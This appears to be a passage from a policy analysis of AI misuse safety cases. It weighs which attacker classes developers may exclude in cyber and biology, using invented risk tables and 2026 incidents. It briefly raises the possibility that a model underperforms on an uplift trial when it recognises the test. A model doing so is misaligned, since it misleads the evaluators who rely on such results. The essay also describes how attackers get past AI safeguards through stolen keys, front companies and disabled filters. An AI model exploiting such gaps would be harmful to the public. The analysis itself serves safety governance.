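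None of this tests C1. Suppose the red team finds that the safeguards add 300 hours to a project. A novice willing to spend 200 hours would give up. Five trained people each working 2,000 hours a year would have 20,000 hours over two years, so the safeguards would take up 1.5 percent of their time. The 300-hour result doesn't show whether such a team exists or whether the assistant would help it.

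For C1, Clymer and colleagues instead cite an "expert assessment of dangerous capability evaluation results", in which specialists look at what the assistant can do without safeguards and judge which routes to harm matter. A developer could strengthen that judgement by testing how much the assistant helps trained scientists, but that would be a different experiment from timing a red team.

The paper also words C1 in two ways. In the summary, C1 is that the assistant can't pose the relevant risks "aside from helping novice actors perform misuse attempts" through the chosen route. In the full safety case, C1 is that the assistant could raise risk above the threshold only through that route, with no mention of novices. If the assistant also helped an expert along that route, the summary's C1 would be false. The full version could still be true, but the argument for C2 would then be incomplete,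 because the risk estimate counts only attempts by novices.

The full version also leaves a smaller gap. Suppose the threshold is 100 expected deaths a year, and the assistant adds 90 through the chosen route and 90 through all the others combined. Neither figure exceeds the threshold, so C1 and C2 could both hold, but the total would be 180 and the developer's main claim would be false. The developer could fix this by adding up the risks from every route and comparing the total with the threshold.

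The example also fits much hacking poorly. It assumes that a novice needs at least two weeks to cause large-scale harm, but the criminal who stole thousands of logins with AI agents needed less than six hours. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to justify when a few requests can do great damage, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open question. They offer the case as one possible method, with highly uncertain numbers.

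C3 depends partly on preventing theft of the model weights, because anyone who stole them could remove the safeguards. The paper's evidence is that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. GTG-50020's failed attempts to get an unreleased Claude model showed that at least some outsiders are motivated to break in.

Safeguards can also be missing without any outsider removing them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in the August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons filters didn't run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even those with basic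 technical backgrounds, who are the attackers in Anthropic's lower threshold.

That doesn't show that any contractor planned a weapon. But if a safety case like this one had included those platforms, C3 would have been false for eleven months, and some of the people with unfiltered access could have been the novices it was supposed to cover.

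## How the choice of excluded attackers should differ between cyber and biology

Before leaving a class of attacker out of a misuse safety case, a developer should work out how much added risk that class accounts for. For each class:

added risk per year = attempts × increase in the chance of success × damage per success

The total is the sum across all classes, and the safety case doesn't cover the share that comes from the excluded ones. Anterola et al. and Clymer et al. build their estimates from the same three quantities.

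Here is the sum for hacking, with invented numbers and damage in millions of dollars:

| Class | Attempts | Increase in chance of success | Damage per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-linked groups | 40 | 0.05 | 10 | 20 |
| Criminal groups | 400 | 0.10 | 2 | 80 |
| Individuals | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 10 |

Leaving out states removes $20 million of the $110 million, or 18 percent. But if each successful state operation did $50 million of damage, states would account for $100 million of a $190 million total, and leaving them out would remove 53 percent. The attackers and the model are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the value assigned to the stolen secrets.

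For biology, the invented damage is in deaths:

| Class | Attempts | Increase in chance of success | Deaths per success | Added deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 20 | 0.0005 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| Expert-backed teams | 2 | 0.005 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| State programmes | 5 | 0.0001 | 10 million | 5,000 |

For a state programme, an attempt here means a project that could end in a deliberate or accidental release. A safety case that covers only novices leaves out 15,000 of the 25,000 expected deaths, or 60 percent. Two expert-backed teams add as many expected deaths as twenty novices because AI raises each team's chance of success by ten times as much. AI raises the chance for state programmes by only 1 in 10,000, but they still account for a fifth of the total because the damage figure invented for this example is so large.

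The formula assumes that AI doesn't change the number of attempts. If criminals had a 20 percent chance of success before AI, their 400 attempts would do $160 million of damage. If AI raised that chance to 30 percent and also drew in enough newcomers to bring the total to 600 attempts, the damage would be $360 million. AI would have added $200 million of damage, not the $80 million the formula gives. Anterola and colleagues therefore also give a fuller version, which compares all three quantities with and without AI.

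An exclusion matters more when safeguards work well against the other attackers, because the excluded ones then account for more of the remaining harm. If filters prevent 90 percent of the deaths that AI would add through novices, the novices' 10,000 falls to 1,000, and the excluded classes account for 94 percent of what remains. The same reduction for criminals and individuals would raise the states' share of the hacking total from 18 to 69 percent. These figures assume that safeguards do nothing against excluded attackers, which is too pessimistic, since Anthropic's filters kept an expert's bird flu project off its stronger models. Even so, a developer that has worked hard to stop novices should expect much of the remaining risk to come from the attackers it excluded.

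### Which inputs have evidence behind them

Damage from hacking has the most evidence behind it, but the estimates are still rough. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, which is a lower bound. The $500 billion excludes intellectual property theft, which is a large part of what state-linked spies do. The evidence is therefore weakest for damage per successful state attack, and changing that number raised the states' share from 18 to 53 percent.

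Attempts are harder to count, and nobody has measured the increase in success directly. Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts to estimate both for ransomware attacks on small firms. The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage than about the chance of success, perhaps partly because a probability can't go above 1.

For state espionage, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and estimated less harm with 2025 AI than without it. The models' responses suggested that AI tools might mislead or hinder a top intelligence service. The models also narrowed the uncertainty ranges they started from, which by itself lowered the averages. These estimates are therefore weak evidence that spies gain nothing from AI.

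Anterola and colleagues' illustrative figures for a model as capable as Mythos Preview support the same conclusion. Their two most skilled classes of attacker account for about $0.25 billion of the $67.9 billion in added harm, less than half a percent. But Anterola and colleagues assumed that nearly all the extra attacks AI makes possible at that level would fail. If those attacks succeeded as often as existing ones, the two classes would add about $3.6 billion, or 5 percent. That share is still small, so a developer could cite these estimates in favour of leaving states out, as long as it added that the starting total omits stolen secrets.

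In biology, none of the inputs comes from observed attacks with AI. Anterola and colleagues point out that nobody can check an estimate against attacks that never happened, and they give no figures for attempts or damage. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), experts warn that uncertain biological data and unwritten laboratory skills make it hard to set a baseline.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk from individuals and groups of up to five people who are not directed by a state or terrorist organisation. It sorts about 220 million people by training, then estimates how many could make a virus, how many of those would try, and how many people an epidemic would kill. In the central scenario, AI raises expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a 90 percent range of 1,200 to 305,000 for the second figure.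 Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimate was 8,000.

The figure of 14,000 is for a possible future model that would enable another 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also help them plan an attack. The laboratory trial of 153 novices found no such gain with the models of mid-2025. In Righetti's central estimates, roughly 90 percent of the increase comes from people without a PhD in laboratory biology, largely because so many of them gain the skill in this scenario.

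Righetti left out states and well-resourced groups, including any group as large as Aum Shinrikyo's weapons team, and therefore suggests reading the result as a lower bound. Because the calculation has no figures for these attackers, it can't show what share of the total a novice-only safety case would leave out.

With inputs this uncertain, a developer that publishes a single percentage for an excluded class will mislead people. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a better method, in which experts give a range for each input and a computer draws many random combinations from those ranges to produce a range for the answer. For expert-backed teams in biology, an honest range might run from almost nothing to most of the total. Readers would still learn more from that range than from an exclusion with no number.

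### Four reasons for leaving a class out

A developer might exclude a class of attackers because it is absent, gains little from AI, or is covered by another control. These are all reasons to think the risk is low. A developer might also exclude a class because safeguards can't stop it, but that is not a reason to think the risk is low.

In biology, criminals who want money are the attackers most likely to be absent, because an epidemic earns them nothing. This also makes the absence of recorded cases more convincing evidence. But in the invented table, each attempt by an expert-backed team adds 5,000 expected deaths, so keeping that class below 100 deaths a year would require fewer than one attempt every fifty years. No search of police files or company logs could show that attempts are that rare.

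The same standard is easier to meet in hacking, because each attempt does less damage. In the invented table, one attempt by an individual adds $10,000, so overlooking a hundred of them would miss less than 1 percent of the total. But this doesn't help a developer exclude any major class of attacker, because all of them already hack. AI itself can also lead an absent class to start making attempts. Righetti assumes that capable models would double the rate at which people with the skill but no biology PhD attempt an attack.

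Claiming that a class of attackers gains little from AI requires a test on that class. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes each attacker as being on a ladder with some rungs already in place, some that AI can supply, and some still missing. An intelligence agency may gain little because it is already near the top, while a beginner may gain little because AI can't yet supply the missing rungs.

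These two situations need different treatment, even if the measured gain is equally small. The agency will probably keep gaining little until models become better than its own staff. The beginner's gain could jump with the next model if that model supplies the last missing step. An exclusion of beginners based on a small measured gain should therefore expire whenever the developer releases a more capable model.

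Gains in biology may stay small for a while, because better planning doesn't help much if the physical work nearly always fails. But Anterola and colleagues point out that some stages have several possible routes. If an attacker has three independent routes, each with a 20 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 49 percent. A developer that tests only one route will underestimate the attacker. Well-staffed groups can try several routes at once, so this error is probably largest for teams and states.

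Another control may cover a class of attackers that the developer's own safeguards don't. Police may catch plotters, suppliers may refuse to sell them materials, and fear of retaliation may restrain a government. The developer has to show that the control works on that class, and must count it only once. Righetti's estimate already allows for some attackers being caught or stopped, so a developer that used it and then subtracted more risk because of the police would count their effect twice. Similarly, if fear of retaliation is the reason the table has only five state projects, it can't also be a reason to ignore those five.

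Safeguards may well be unable to stop the best intelligence agencies, but admitting this doesn't change any number in the formula. In the invented hacking table, states add $20 million whether or not the developer admits that its filters won't stop them. After admitting it, the developer can still claim that misuse by criminals and individuals will add no more than a certain amount, but it can't claim that about misuse in general. With a limit of $100 million, the model would pass with states left out, at $90 million, and fail with them included, at $110 million.

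A developer should still answer for attackers that no filter could stop, because it can also delay the release, restrict who gets the model, or remove a dangerous ability. The developer has a better argument for leaving out a state if the state could get the same help elsewhere, from a rival's product or a model the state runs itself. This is a claim that the state gains little from the developer's model, so the developer needs evidence about how good the alternatives are.

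### One exclusion, several, or none

Excluding the same attackers in every domain would make safety cases easier to compare. Anterola and colleagues warn that when each company sets its own terms, the company with the weakest terms puts pressure on the rest. A common rule such as "no safety case covers states" would remove that freedom. In the invented tables, the rule also looks harmless because it removes 18 percent of the total in hacking and 20 percent in biology.

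That similarity is a coincidence. A common rule of covering only novices would remove 60 percent in biology and 91 percent in hacking, even if every individual hacker counted as a novice. A common rule would also need different reasons in each field. States hack constantly, so a developer can't exclude them from hacking on the grounds that they don't attack, whereas in biology it might reasonably argue that they seldom want an epidemic. Supporters of a single rule could reply that companies should at least use the same list of attacker classes and publish a figure for each one, whether or not they cover it. That is a good idea, but it would standardize how companies report attackers rather than which ones they exclude.

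Excluding different attackers for cyber and biology fits the evidence better than using the same exclusion for both, but it gives developers more room to choose the exclusions that suit them. A company could leave out whichever class of attacker its safeguards fail against and describe this as a judgement about the domain. Publishing an estimate of how much the excluded class contributes to the risk would make that harder, because outsiders could dispute the estimate.

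Cyber and biology are also each too broad for a single list of excluded attackers, so a developer should tie each exclusion to a particular route to harm. In Murray and colleagues' nine hacking scenarios, amateur phishing gained the most from 2025 AI and state espionage gained nothing. In biology, a toxin suits a government assassin, but a contagious virus doesn't.

Some people would stop sorting attackers into classes and describe them only by skill, money and persistence. This has become more attractive since Anthropic reported that an attack's sophistication no longer indicates who is behind it. A filter also can't detect who employs the user, but developers can test it against an attacker with a given number of hours and dollars. Clymer and colleagues already measure safeguards by the hours it takes to defeat them.

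Biologists' risk assessments already define levels of attacker capability that a safety case could use. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes "moderately capable groups" as having hundreds of researchers with PhD-level but not world-class abilities. Righetti lists five levels. The lowest is amateurs with $10,000 to $1 million, and the highest is world-class teams with as much as $10 billion. The top two levels may both include state-affiliated groups, so a private laboratory and a government one can share a level. This is appropriate if the question is whether they could get past a filter.

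But the formula also includes the number of attempts and the damage, which depend on what people want. A cult and a vaccine company might have the same staff and equipment, but nobody expects the same number of attacks from them. Skill is also a doubtful measure of risk in hacking. When Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from their risk score for banned accounts, the ranking of all 832 hardly changed and the top six stayed in the same order. Some similarity was inevitable because skill was only part of the original score, but a safety case that set its cutoff at a certain level of skill could still leave out dangerous people on both sides of it.

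Supporters can answer that money and persistence may work better than skill, though nobody has tested this. Using both descriptions is probably most workable. Motive and employer help to estimate the number of attempts and the damage, while hours, money and skill help to decide how hard a red team should test the safeguards. The safety case can then state that its safeguards hold against, for example, 2,000 hours of skilled work, and give a separate estimate of how many criminals, cults and governments are likely to exceed that.

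### Applying this to the 2026 cases

GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group, fails most of the tests for exclusion. It was using the model, so it wasn't absent. Its self-repairing software makes it hard to argue that the group gained little, or that ordinary security products were a reliable substitute for the developer's safeguards. Anthropic found and disrupted the group, though only after it had stolen a great deal, which weakens the remaining argument that a developer can't stop such a group. A claim that excluded all state-linked hackers as unstoppable would therefore be too broad, as well as uninformative about the risk.

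In other cases, an exclusion based on the attacker's employer can be impossible to apply. Outsiders don't know whether the students in Changsha worked for the Chinese government, or whether a contractor or a volunteer attacked Taiwan in July. A developer that had excluded state-linked groups still couldn't say whether its safety case had covered these operations.

Anterola and colleagues assign attacks through companies that hold other companies' data to their second most skilled class of attacker, assuming that few people can carry them out. But one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate did so with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A developer that left the top two classes out of its safety case as "states" would have excluded an ordinary extortion business.

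So in hacking, a developer shouldn't at present leave out any class of attacker on the grounds that it is absent or would gain little. It can reasonably say that its safeguards won't hold against the top-priority operations of the most capable governments, but it should estimate what those operations would add and include that in the total.

In biology, a safety case that covered only novices would leave out all five projects in Anthropic's September report, because trained scientists ran them. Nobody has shown that any of the five was meant to produce a weapon, so the risk they added may be close to zero. But the developer would have to justify that claim, and Anthropic no longer claims that its newest models give experts little help. The safety case should therefore include expert-backed teams, even if there are few of them.

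A safety case can leave profit-seeking criminals out of its section on epidemics. The argument for leaving out state programmes is narrower. Governments' lack of interest in starting an epidemic is a fair reason to exclude deliberate release by a state, but not accidents during dangerous research or the use of toxins, which governments have used to kill people. A developer that excluded "states" without distinguishing these three risks would be applying the argument about deliberate release to all of them.

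### Vetting, trusted access and shared intelligence

Trusted-access programmes, such as Anthropic's for security professionals, place fewer restrictions on people the developer has checked. Clymer and colleagues also include identity checks in their hypothetical safeguards to make it harder for banned users to return. In their example, the developer reports the worst cases to the authorities.

These measures work best against the attackers whom a safety case usually covers anyway. Anterola and colleagues assume that trusted access would cut the harm added by the least skilled attackers to a thousandth of its level under public access, but the harm added by the most skilled only to about a tenth. Skilled attackers can gain access through front companies, insiders or somebody else's account. Under all their assumptions together, trusted access cuts the total added harm from $67.9 billion to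 about $0.3 billion, while the share added by the two most skilled classes rises from about 0.4 percent to nearly 4 percent.

If the assumptions are right, the fall in the total matters far more than the rise in the share. Nobody has measured the assumed values, which the researchers call targets for an auditor to check. To bring the total below $1 billion, a programme would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of the level under public access.

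In the 2026 cases, several attackers used stolen access keys, which get around an identity check because the account belongs to someone who passed it. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate also claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into and extorted. If that is true, the affiliate could have applied for trusted access with genuine evidence of security work.

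Anthropic reported no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models in the eight months its report covered. This is encouraging but weak evidence about the effect of vetting alone, because those models also have other safeguards, Mythos had few users, and the company can only report the misuse it finds.

In biology, an identity check would stop most novices, who have no laboratory or employer to vouch for them. It would be much less useful against a state programme. A virologist at a government institute may have real qualifications and a real medical project, and may not know what else the government plans to do with the results. To cover state programmes, the developer would also need to judge the institution, check on the project as it develops, and be willing to refuse good scientists because of where they work. Many would consider that unfair, and it would slow useful research.

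Intelligence sharing helps with attackers who have already got through. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic regularly gives government and industry partners technical traces and findings from its investigations. A company that learns of an intrusion early can fix the security gap before the attacker finishes, which reduces the damage per success. Other AI companies can look for the same person on their own systems, which reduces the number of attempts. Neither response helps much if the attack takes six hours and the warning arrives the next week.

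Biological projects are slower than cyberattacks, so a warning is more likely to arrive in time, but it only helps if somebody can act on it. Police can arrest a novice or search a private laboratory, as they did with the ricin plotters in India. Local police won't raid their own government's project, and foreign governments can only watch, protest or impose sanctions. A developer shouldn't count intelligence sharing as a safeguard against state programmes unless it can say who would receive the warning and what they could do.

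### When to reopen an exclusion

A developer should reconsider excluding a class of attackers when it finds evidence against its reason for the exclusion. It should therefore look for attempted attacks if it assumed that no such attackers exist, and for failures of the control if it relied on one that someone else runs.

| Reason for the exclusion | Finding in hacking that should reopen it | Finding in biology that should reopen it |
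|---|---|---|
| The class is absent | Confirmed attacks by that class | One credible attempt, even a failed one |
| It gains little | The model completes work that the class couldn't do before | A trial can't rule out a large gain for trained people |
| Another control covers it | Attackers take over trusted accounts | A supplier or vetting body approves somebody it should have refused |
| Safeguards can't stop it | A new defence works, or the estimated harm rises | The same |

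A developer can reopen an exclusion on less evidence in biology because each attempt could do much more damage. One failed plot by trained people would be enough to show that this class of attackers exists. In hacking, a developer wouldn't learn much about a class with thousands of members from a single amateur attack.

Decisions to exclude attackers because a model helps them only a little need the closest monitoring, because the evidence behind them can go out of date within weeks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed all ten attempts at a simulated network attack, while Mythos Preview, announced in April, completed it in six of ten attempts. A developer that had concluded in February that its models couldn't run such an attack for a beginner would have had reason to doubt that about two months later, because of its next model.

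Ten attempts are also too few to support an exclusion. If a model fails all ten, its true success rate could still be as high as about 31 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Anterola and colleagues propose that a model should trigger stronger safeguards only when tests show with confidence that its success rate is above zero. That rule is reasonable for raising an alarm, but a developer who excludes an attacker is claiming that the gain is small, and should lose the exclusion if the tests leave a large gain plausible.

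Anthropic has run trials to measure how much its models improve written biological plans. The gain was 1.82 times with Opus 4 and 1.97 times with Opus 4.5, just under the company's preset warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues note that the trials were small, that the published results have no confidence intervals, and that a model might do worse if it recognised the test. All three models pass if a model fails only when its gain has definitely reached 2, but Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 would probably both fail if the trial had to rule out a gain of 2.

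A developer also has to decide in advance what to do if a new finding calls an exclusion into question. The month that Clymer and colleagues allow for repairs may be quick enough for a biological project that takes a year. But one criminal can hack hundreds of organisations in a month, so for cyber the developer should restrict the relevant abilities as soon as the finding comes in and reassess the safety case afterwards.
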